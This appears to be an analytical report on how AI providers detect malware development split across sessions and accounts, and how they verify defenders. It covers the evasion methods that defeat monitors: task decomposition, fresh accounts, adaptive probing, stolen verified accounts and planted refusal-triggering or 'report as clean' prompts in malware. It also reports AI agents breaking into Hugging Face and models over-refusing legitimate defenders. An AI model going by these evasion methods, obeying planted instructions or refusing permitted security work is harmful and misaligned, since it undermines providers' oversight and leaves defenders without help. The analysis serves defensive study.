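In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues studied how to set such a threshold. They found that a simple monitor with a calibrated threshold was competitive with more complicated statistical methods. Their data came from mathematical reasoning and red-teaming, so the result may not carry over to coding projects split into smaller tasks.

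Rereading a long session takes a lot of computation. In a session of 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 5,050 messages' worth of text, while one that reads each message once processes 100. A provider can save money by reusing earlier computation or checking less often, but less frequent checks give the attacker more time.

An attacker can escape a sequential monitor by starting a new session, since the monitor then has no earlier conversation to read. Pramod and colleagues also caution that good results on their benchmark don't show how a monitor would handle an attacker who tries to defeat it.

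### Classifiers on internal states

A classifier that reads the assistant model's internal states, such as the one OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Astra, adds much less computation than a second language model because the assistant's model has already computed those states. Anthropic uses similar detectors, but Guru and colleagues give no detection rates for them.

A classifier that reads the model's internal states can respond to earlier requests in the same session, because those states depend on everything in the model's working memory. Other sessions affect it only if something from them, such as a project file, is back in the working memory.

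A monitor that reads a model's internal states may also have trouble with individual parts of a split task. In their 2025 study of covert misuse, Brown and colleagues compared the internal states that different prompts produced in Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. Jailbreak prompts produced states similar to those for dangerous questions that models refuse. The parts of split questions mostly produced states similar to those for questions that models answer, and splitting a question into more parts made the parts look more harmless. The study compared states on a two-dimensional map of one small model and did not test a deployed classifier, but it suggests that a harmless-looking request can remain ambiguous even when a monitor has access to the model's internal states.

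### Inspecting the project's files

A project's files can combine parts that the assistant worked on in separate sessions, so someone who inspects the whole project may recognize malware even if no single conversation reveals it. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) recommends inspecting the files that coding assistants write, because harmful material can appear there without appearing in the chat.

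Inspecting only the latest edit can miss a task that has been split up, just as filtering one request at a time can. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) therefore has reviewer models judge the accumulated changes after a coding assistant has worked through a series of tickets. The tickets look routine but together introduce a security flaw into a company's own software. The benchmark was run on nine assistants, usually with a new session for each ticket, and a separate version let the assistant remember earlier tickets to measure how much the lack of memory mattered. Finding such a flaw differs from recognizing that an entire project is malware, so the results may not apply directly to malware developers.

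Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to catch a split-up task. Pramod and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, but a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

File inspection is also limited to what the assistant opens or writes, so a developer who assembles the parts elsewhere may never show the provider a complete project. Rereading a large project after every edit would be slow and costly, so a provider might inspect the files only after another safeguard raises an alarm.

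### Remembering an account's earlier requests

A provider can also keep a record of each account's requests across sessions. The simplest version checks only the most recent requests, so an attacker can hide harmful requests by sending enough harmless ones after them. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that instead keeps up to 30 of the account's most suspicious requests, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads this record and decides whether the user seems to be pursuing a harmful project.

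For example, suppose 10 of an account's 400 requests are suspicious and spread evenly over time. The latest 100 requests would contain only two or three of them. The record could contain all 10, but only if the classifier that scores individual requests ranks them above most of the others. If each part of the split task looks ordinary, the record may keep unrelated requests instead.

Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The record raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model trained specifically for the job. The larger model may have been better at seeing how the requests fitted together.

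These results probably overstate how well the defence would work on malware developers. The researchers built their test users from exam-style questions rather than software projects, and trained the scoring classifier on a fifth of the harmful and harmless prompts. Even so, an attacker who mixed in many harmless requests could greatly increase false alarms. The defence needs fairly little storage and computation, since the provider stores a few dozen requests per user and makes one additional model call for each new request.

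A monitor that reads the full log doesn't have to choose which requests to keep, so it can't keep the wrong ones. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes a scenario with 23 sessions of one message each, only three of which belong to the attack. A monitor that read the full log caught the attack. One short scenario is weak evidence of the detection rate over months of work, where the log would be far longer.

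OpenAI's deployed safeguards keep some information across conversations by recording strikes against accounts and giving monitors wider context for high-risk users. An attacker who opens a new account starts with an empty record unless the provider links it to the old one.

### Summaries for human review

People can't read thousands of long sessions, so a provider may give reviewers a summary of the requests, the files and what the assistant did. Guru and colleagues wrote summaries of accounts Anthropic had already caught, so their work doesn't show how many attackers a reviewer would find by reading such summaries.

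A summary also has to include the right information. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 attack techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A reviewer who received only a list of techniques might have thought the campaign unremarkable, because the list wouldn't show that Claude carried out many of the steps without supervision.

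The monitor in the first table that scored selected quotations is the closest thing to a tested summary. One model call picked out the relevant passages and another scored them. This monitor caught 93 percent of the harmful conversations and had the best timing. Quotations also let a reviewer check what the user wrote, but the second call can't score anything the first leaves out.

The monitor's false-alarm rate determines how much work reaches the reviewers. On a service with 100,000 conversations a day, flagging 10 percent would produce 10,000 summaries, which would take more than 800 hours to read at five minutes each. A provider could have people review only a small fraction of conversations, and would need another way to choose them.

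### Comparing requests from different accounts

Some monitors look for related requests across all of a provider's users. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built one, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to a group of similar requests. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group contains enough suspicious requests, the system uses a language model to review the related conversations together and determine whether to block the new request.

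The researchers tested this on hacking exercises that an AI system had split among many accounts. They hid the attacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
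| 10 | Grouping across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped in both cases. The language model processed so few requests that about 99 percent of them had almost no extra delay. But real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Even at that rate, 272 harmful conversations would come with 27,200 harmless ones, and the system would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. At most 40 percent of the interrupted conversations would be harmful.

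Six testers who knew how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user identities. They found that superficial changes in wording could spread one attack across several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to search several related groups. The improved monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same approach from different accounts.

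Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, went further and assumed that the provider had no information about who sent each request. TwinGate uses two embedding models. The researchers trained one to place requests with the same malicious goal close together, even if their subjects differ. They left the other unchanged, and it helps prevent false alarms when legitimate users ask about the same subject. Both models are small enough to run while the main model is reading the request, so they add little delay.

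On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of malicious goals with a false-alarm rate below 0.2 percent. Simulated attackers that adapted to it succeeded 18 percent of the time. These results are much better than the clustering monitor's, but the tests differed. The malicious goals in TwinGate's test came mostly from existing collections of harmful questions, which the researchers had split automatically.

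Sun and colleagues got very different results from a harder test involving accounts that a provider can't connect. They built 91 forbidden tasks whose parts they could test by running them, and collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same functions. A defence was allowed to block at most 1 percent of these requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. All ten policies they tested, including one with no defence, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt against the policies that stayed within these limits, and all succeeded by the second.

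TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting chosen for this test, and neither did a system modelled on earlier work by Brown and colleagues that grouped requests across accounts. Bowen Sun is the first author of both the TwinGate paper and the later paper reporting this test, so he was reporting a failure of his own system. The public version of TwinGate cut off long inputs, which may have contributed. But the main difference is probably that the clustering monitor's traffic was mostly ordinary work, whereas many legitimate users in this test wanted exactly what the attacker wanted.

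The later test is deliberately severe, because a monitor cannot tell from the content of a request whether an attacker sent it. With only one legitimate request for each attack request, a monitor that kept a running summary cut the attacker's success rate to about 40 percent on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84 percent after five attempts. Monitoring across accounts may therefore work better for unusual functions than for the common ones that make up much of a malware project.

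### Linking accounts to one attacker

Similar requests don't prove that the same person is collecting the answers, since several strangers could have sent them. Sun and colleagues show that the provider can't determine which is the case from anything it calculates from the requests, including summaries and internal states. It needs other evidence of who is behind the accounts.

A developer who opens a new account has to bring the project code along to continue working on it, so unusual file names, comments or mistakes may reappear and help link the accounts. Payment details and network addresses can also connect accounts. But colleagues may share a company card and an office network, so linking their accounts could make several harmless projects look like one harmful one. None of these studies measures how often payment details or network addresses link accounts wrongly.

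In practice, investigators have linked separate accounts or operators to a single operation, as OpenAI did with ScopeCreep's disposable accounts. In its September report, Anthropic describes several operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The operators seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation. Anthropic doesn't report how long it took to connect them.

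Linking accounts by payment details can fail when credentials are stolen. One of the ShinyHunters operators used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and the payment record for that key would have led investigators to the key's owner.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much recognizing regular legitimate users would help an ideal defence that knew exactly which function each request provided. To stop every attack on the first attempt, the defence had to block about 17.5 percent of legitimate requests for the same functions if every user looked new, but only 0.8 percent if legitimate users came back in recognizable groups. Even in the second case, attackers succeeded 37 percent of the time with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen.

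Making new accounts harder to get would reduce the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks and note that switching accounts rapidly may itself look unusual. These checks would also affect legitimate users who prefer not to identify themselves or can't easily do so.

### Blocking during the work or banning afterwards

A ban can come too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic describes a break-in at a software company where the attacker went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another break-in, the attacker used one stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the session the next day might still prevent further attacks, but couldn't recover the stolen data. Likewise, a banned malware developer keeps any code the assistant has already written.

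Immediate blocking could prevent this, but Anthropic's real-time blocking works on single requests, while evidence of a split project builds up over time. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, grouping requests across accounts reduced one measure of the delay before detection from about 37 harmful steps to 25, which could still be enough to finish a small program.

An attacker who is blocked immediately also learns what the safeguard allows. Sun and colleagues tested an automated attacker whose only feedback was whether each request had been blocked. It learned to succeed in 99.4 percent of cases, compared with 47.2 percent for an attacker that kept to a fixed approach. A provider that waits and bans several connected accounts together reveals less about its safeguards, but it keeps helping those accounts in the meantime. It probably makes sense to block requests that could cause immediate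 harm and to delay action only when investigators can limit what the attacker gains from the delay.

### False alarms on long projects

Even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt many long projects, because the risk grows with each request, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. If each legitimate request has an independent 0.2 percent chance of raising a false alarm, a project with 60 requests has about an 11 percent chance of being interrupted, and a project with 500 requests has about a 63 percent chance. In practice, false alarms would probably be concentrated in certain kinds of project, such as security research, so fewer projects would be affected but some would be interrupted repeatedly.

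A safeguard that remembers the most suspicious requests can also wrongly flag legitimate projects because they are long. If 5 percent of a legitimate programmer's requests look somewhat suspicious, a project with 40 requests produces two of them, while one with 600 produces 30, enough to fill the record that Brown and colleagues tested, even though the programmer behaved the same way throughout. A provider should therefore compare long projects with other long projects instead of applying one threshold to all projects.

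Monitors can also flag requests that the assistant refused. Pramod and colleagues created conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models they used to judge the assistant's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. The researchers count these as false alarms because no harm followed. An investigator might disagree, since an openly malicious request is evidence about the user even if the assistant refuses it. Blocking the conversation and recording the attempt should probably be separate decisions.

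### Privacy and data retention

Every safeguard that relies on records of earlier activity needs stored data, and how long the provider keeps that data limits what the safeguard can catch. If a provider deleted its records after 30 days, for example, they would never show the whole of a three-month project. Longer storage would help investigators, but a leak would then expose more of every customer's code.

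How much user data a safeguard stores depends on its design. A record of 30 suspicious requests per account contains little about most users, but that little is likely to be sensitive. The clustering monitor keeps suspicious conversations from many accounts and can show them together to a language model, so one customer's confidential code could be used as evidence against another customer. TwinGate has to store a numerical representation of earlier requests from all users, though it doesn't need their names or addresses.

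Summaries can reduce how much code human reviewers read, but an automated system still has to process the full session to write them. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users and regard its false alarms as both an ethical and a technical problem.

### How the safeguards compare

In the table, "untested" means that none of these studies measured the combination. The companies may have tested it without publishing the results.

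| Safeguard | Within a session | Across sessions | Across accounts | Across providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads the conversation | Caught up to 96%, with up to 10% false alarms | Loses the earlier conversation | Cannot connect them | Cannot see the other provider |
| Classifier on internal states | Can respond to earlier requests; untested | Only if earlier material returns; untested | Cannot connect them | Cannot see the other provider |
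| File inspection | Can examine the combined code; no detection rate for malware | Works only if the files stay together; no detection rate for malware | Only if the same project returns; untested | Only if the user brings the parts together; untested |
| Record of suspicious requests | Can include them; not measured separately | AUC up to 0.86; weaker when harmless requests dilute the evidence | Starts again with each account | Cannot see the other provider |
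| Summary for a reviewer | Selected quotations caught 93%; human review untested | Possible if the summaries are combined; untested | Requires account linking; untested | Requires companies to share information; untested |
| Grouping similar requests | Caught all 29 split attacks in one red-team exercise | Can group them; not measured separately | Caught 66–87% in one study; failed in another with many similar legitimate requests | Cannot see the other provider |
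| Linking accounts by code, payment or network | Not needed | Not needed within one account | Investigators have linked accounts; error rates untested | Possible when companies share information; success rate untested |

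## Can safeguards refuse criminals without refusing defenders?

Defenders have to read attack commands, take malware apart and sometimes write exploits to check that a repair works. A safeguard triggered by this material will block some defenders as well as criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by verifying certain users and refusing them less often, but verification takes time and helps some defenders much less than others.

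### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its security team wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions from the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

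*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, based on Hugging Face's later technical account. That account describes the problem more mildly than the first. It says the models refused "a large part of that work", so they apparently did some of the analysis.

Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* uses the case to illustrate the penalty in its title, which it defines as the friction when guardrails meant to protect the public interfere with legitimate security work. Talos writes that changing models delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't report a delay. It says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that using its own machines kept the stolen credentials in house. The failed attempts must have taken some time, but nobody has said how much. Talos is probably right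 that most organizations would have lost more time, since Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as its business and could switch quickly.

The case is weaker evidence about what criminals use. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had powered the attack, and it pointed out that no usage policy bound the attacker while its own team was blocked. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing with their security refusals reduced. Criminals can't normally get a leading model with its refusals reduced in this way. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

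### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false one. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent.

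The refusal rate varied far more between tasks. It was 43.8 percent for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3 percent for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague advice as a refusal, so some of these students probably got partial help.

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that used words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. Part of this gap may come from differences in what the students wanted, because Campbell and colleagues seem to have sorted the students' requests by keyword, though they describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. The words alone also predicted refusals poorly. A classifier given only whether a request contained such words or a claim of permission had an AUC of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. One given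 a numerical representation of the whole request reached 0.83. The models therefore seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones.

Surprisingly, students who said they had permission met more refusals than those who didn't, 21.8 percent against 11.6 percent. The claims may not have caused the refusals, since people may explain themselves mainly when a request looks bad. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused requests and tried again, and the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. But if they retried only the refused requests, the rate could hardly have risen, and some of those requests might have been answered on a second try even with the claims left in. They would have needed to resend the same requests unchanged as a comparison.

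The study's highest rate, 50 percent, was for requests with both a claim of permission and suspicious words. Judging from the other published percentages, this group contained only about ten requests, so the figure is very weak evidence.

In the logs from attackers' machines, by contrast, false claims of permission usually got the attackers what they wanted. Both findings could be correct, because the students made single requests to older models, while the attackers used newer coding assistants and could improve their story after each refusal. If that explains the difference, claiming permission helps a persistent liar more than an honest person who states it once.

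There is less evidence on newer models, but in one case the results were worse for defenders. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a test in which models played four kinds of security analyst and examined about 80,000 simulated log records to judge whether they were real. Talos had to exclude Claude Fable because safeguards blocked 21 of its 31 attempts, leaving 10 of the 20 planned analyses missing even after retries. A usable result required reports from all four analysts, and Talos never got a complete set from Fable. If each analysis had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 6 percent of the time, so refusals disrupt a workflow with several steps more than the refusal rate for a single request suggests.

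OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all five sets at every level of reasoning effort. Talos allowed retries, so Sol may have refused occasionally, but the result shows that a capable model doesn't have to block this work. Claude Sonnet 5 never refused at the two lowest effort settings but refused ten times at the three highest. This may be because the model reads more attack material in a longer investigation, but Talos didn't test the cause.

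Chat models refused none of the log analysis requests in the students' competition, but safeguards blocked the same task for both Hugging Face and Talos. The students sent single messages, while the investigators in 2026 had agents read whole logs. By then, providers had also added classifiers that check such material separately from the model. These classifiers may be reacting to the attack commands in the evidence rather than to the investigator's request.

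### Judging what the answer would do

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that a provider judge the technical substance of a request and ignore the user's stated purpose. In their example, two requests for identical actions had different introductions, and three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

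Their framework, developed mostly at the AI security company Irregular, has experts rate each request on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

For example, a model contributes little to an attack by checking private code for common flaws. It contributes much more by writing exploits for those flaws, and if it also finds targets and uses the exploits on them, the attacker has almost nothing left to do.

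By these standards, an assistant should usually explain an attack log, whoever asks. Explaining the log carries out no part of an attack, and defenders often need this help. This policy would also give people less reason to invent a client, because the claim wouldn't affect the assistant's decision.

It would not protect against task decomposition, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not settle how to handle requests that rate highly for both attack and defence. Someone with a working exploit for a known flaw can use it to test a repair or to break into a company that hasn't made the repair yet. For such requests, the provider must refuse some defenders, help some criminals, or find out who is asking.

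### Malware that tries to cause a refusal

Some attackers have begun to use refusals to protect themselves. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained an unrelated request for help with a nuclear weapon, written in a comment, which is text the computer ignores when it runs the script. ESET thinks the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

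ESET also collects related cases from the security companies Socket and StepSecurity. Some malicious software packages contained false instructions telling the model to report the package as clean, and one contained a huge amount of repeated text, apparently to fill the model's context window. These tricks work only if the model follows the attacker's instructions or runs out of context, whereas GuardBreaker only requires the model to follow its developer's rules. A model that recognizes GuardBreaker's comment as part of the evidence should continue the analysis, but a separate classifier that scans everything the model reads might still stop it.

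ESET doesn't report that GuardBreaker defeated any scanner. The script is good evidence that the group expected its target to use AI for defence, but it doesn't show how often the trick works.

Juraj Janosik, the company's vice president for AI, told Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, that AI analysis needs support from other layers, including behavioural analysis, reputation systems, sandboxing and human experts. A sandbox runs a suspicious program in isolation and records what it does, so a comment can't influence the result. Janosik added that some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

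A scanner should therefore never treat a refusal as a sign that a file is clean. A file that makes the model refuse deserves a closer look for that reason alone. A writer for Cisco Talos agrees that a person should review refusals, but warns that waiting for that review may give the attacker time to finish.

### What OpenAI's verified users get

Verified access is meant for requests whose content doesn't show whether the user is a defender or a criminal. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access in the company's programme as of May. When OpenAI asked for an exploit for a published flaw to confirm that a repair worked, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined or offered safer alternatives, while the version for verified users wrote the exploit and tested it on a local copy. The verified version declined to use the exploit on a live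 target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, did so when asked.

These examples come from OpenAI itself and don't measure how often verified users are still refused. The request as printed also omits who owned the live target. Protection at the most permissive level therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI has let in and how it monitors them. For the middle level, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping access to a system after a break-in), malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

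OpenAI now offers this access through Daybreak, its range of security products, in two tiers called Blue and Red. The table shows what each tier unlocked in late November 2026.

| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
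| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Any adult can apply for Blue, which covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red covers authorized attacks and controlled vulnerability research. Only organizations can apply for Red, though a few individuals have it as an exception. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, security skills, planned work and identity. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

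An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from several capable models, but not from GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. This restriction limits the damage if OpenAI misjudges an individual, but it also gives independent researchers weaker help than a company's staff, even when they do the same work.

An approved security team can also meet the ordinary refusals in the middle of an attack if it never finished the setup. The wider permissions are off by default, so an administrator has to enable them and the user has to switch them on for the request. Some safeguards remain even with Red.

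After the Hugging Face break-in, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. That overstates the problem, because OpenAI had listed malware analysis among its programme's uses two months earlier. But a company that first needs access during an attack has to apply and wait for a review. Hugging Face joined the programme only afterwards, and OpenAI says Hugging Face's team had already begun investigating with open models when the two companies made contact.

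### Anthropic's programme and the Mythos models

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly distinguishes Defense Access from Red Team Access. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters apply as individuals, and Anthropic currently gives them only Defense Access.

In a September letter about the programme, a copy of which a third party posted online, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ransomware development would remain blocked whatever the user's status. Verified users who think a safeguard has wrongly stopped permitted work can submit the details for review through a form. The review may improve the safeguard, but it is little use to someone who needs an answer within the hour.

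Verification didn't solve the problem in the Cisco Talos test. Talos was blocked in 21 of 31 attempts, even though its account was in the verification programme and had what Talos describes as relaxed guardrails. However, a July version of Anthropic's help page said the programme covered Opus and Sonnet. If those terms applied during Talos's early tests, its verified status may not have relaxed Fable's guardrails, and the result would show a gap in the programme's coverage more than a failure of verification.

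Anthropic also generally requires enrolled users to let it retain their data, so that it can watch for misuse. This is a reasonable condition for wider permissions, but it is awkward in an investigation because the logs of a break-in can contain passwords and customers' information. Hugging Face saw it as an advantage that this material never left its machines.

Anthropic first gave its most capable models to a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, to a few organizations that protect the most important software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this gave them time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic has since put Mythos 5 into its product Claude Security and plans to add it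 to partners' tools.

Offering the model inside a security product that allows only certain kinds of work could reduce the need to judge each user's purpose. A tool that only scans a customer's own code, for instance, would be of limited use to someone writing malware, but also to a defender whose problem the product's designers didn't foresee.

### Stolen and shared accounts

There appears to be no public case of a criminal using a stolen or shared verified account. Such accounts are newer and fewer than ordinary ones, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published figures on their misuse, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that criminals don't use them.

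Criminals could steal access meant for verified defenders. Help Net Security reports that the attacker in the OALABS case had several stolen copies of Claude Code in his folder, which suggests that he took them routinely. If one of them had belonged to a verified security team, he might have gained that team's permissions.

Stolen accounts could matter more than false applications. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of whom are criminals, and the provider accepts 95 percent of the honest applicants and 5 percent of the criminals. That lets in 9,405 honest users and five criminals, so the criminals' share falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, though 495 honest people go without access. If thieves later take over one in 500 of the honest accounts, that adds about 19 criminals, almost four times as many as got through the check.

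Both companies ask for security measures, which protect against different kinds of theft. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to have a login that resists phishing. Organizations can instead confirm that their own login system does. This should stop a thief who tricks someone into giving up a password, but it may not stop one who copies an assistant that is already signed in. In its instructions for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tells customers to check that their network address is on an approved list. The list would make a stolen key useless outside the customer's network, but an intruder inside the network could still use it.

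Sharing is harder to detect because the account's owner cooperates. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for outsiders. This rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but OpenAI still has to notice that someone else is sending the requests.

### Do refusals only move criminals to other models?

Researchers at OALABS oppose broader refusals because they think these would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restricted models. Cisco Talos makes the same argument about open-weight models, writing that attackers don't need a jailbreak because they can choose a model that refuses little or remove the safety training from one that refuses more. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's logs switched models after a refusal.

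The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the more an attacker loses by switching to them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Talos says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but gives no measurement.

If the lag has stayed the same, a criminal who uses only open-weight models in December 2026 has access to roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had between May and August. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, came out in July, so open-weight models would match it between November 2026 and February 2027. Test scores don't exactly predict successful break-ins, but these dates suggest that keeping criminals from using a hosted model delays their access to its abilities by months rather than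 years.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. If a company repairs a flaw in that time, the flaw will be gone by the time criminals get a model that could have found it. For companies that repair nothing, the delay only postpones the attack.

Switching also takes money and effort. In its advice to defenders, Cisco Talos warns that running a large model privately requires scarce hardware, a big initial investment and specialized staff. Criminals would need these too, which Talos doesn't mention when it writes that they face no penalty. They could instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, but this might leave records with the company. A weaker model also makes more mistakes, which probably hold back novices most.

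The uplift example from the discussion of adaptive attackers can include this alternative. In that example, a project took 30 days with an unguarded assistant, which 40 out of 100 attackers would complete, and 75 days with a guarded one, which five would complete. Suppose an open-weight model would do the job in 50 days, and 15 attackers would persist that long. An attacker who knows his options takes the faster route:

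time needed = the smaller of (time with the guarded assistant, time with the open-weight model)

The safeguards then reduce successful attacks from 40 to 15, instead of to five. They still prevent 25 attacks, so they do more than move criminals elsewhere. But making the guarded assistant even harder to misuse would not prevent any more attacks, because everyone who persists already uses the open-weight model. Any additional refusals of legitimate requests would therefore have no benefit. As open-weight models improve, the 50 days will shrink, and so will the amount of strictness worth having.

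The providers know something about the first of these times but little about the second, because attackers who leave stop appearing in their records. This loss of information is a drawback of refusal, because the companies have used attackers' requests to trace and disrupt the attackers' operations, and they can't do that when an attacker works on his own machine.

If open-weight models are so good that refusals hardly slow an attacker down, a defender who meets a refusal can use one too, as Hugging Face did. The attacker's remaining advantage is mostly in preparation. An attacker can choose a model before starting, while a defender may first learn of a refusal during the attack and may have an employer who doesn't allow unvetted models. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Talos suggests a gateway that automatically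 sends refused requests to such a model. The team can then keep using the stronger hosted model for everything else, but it has to maintain two systems that may interpret the same request differently.
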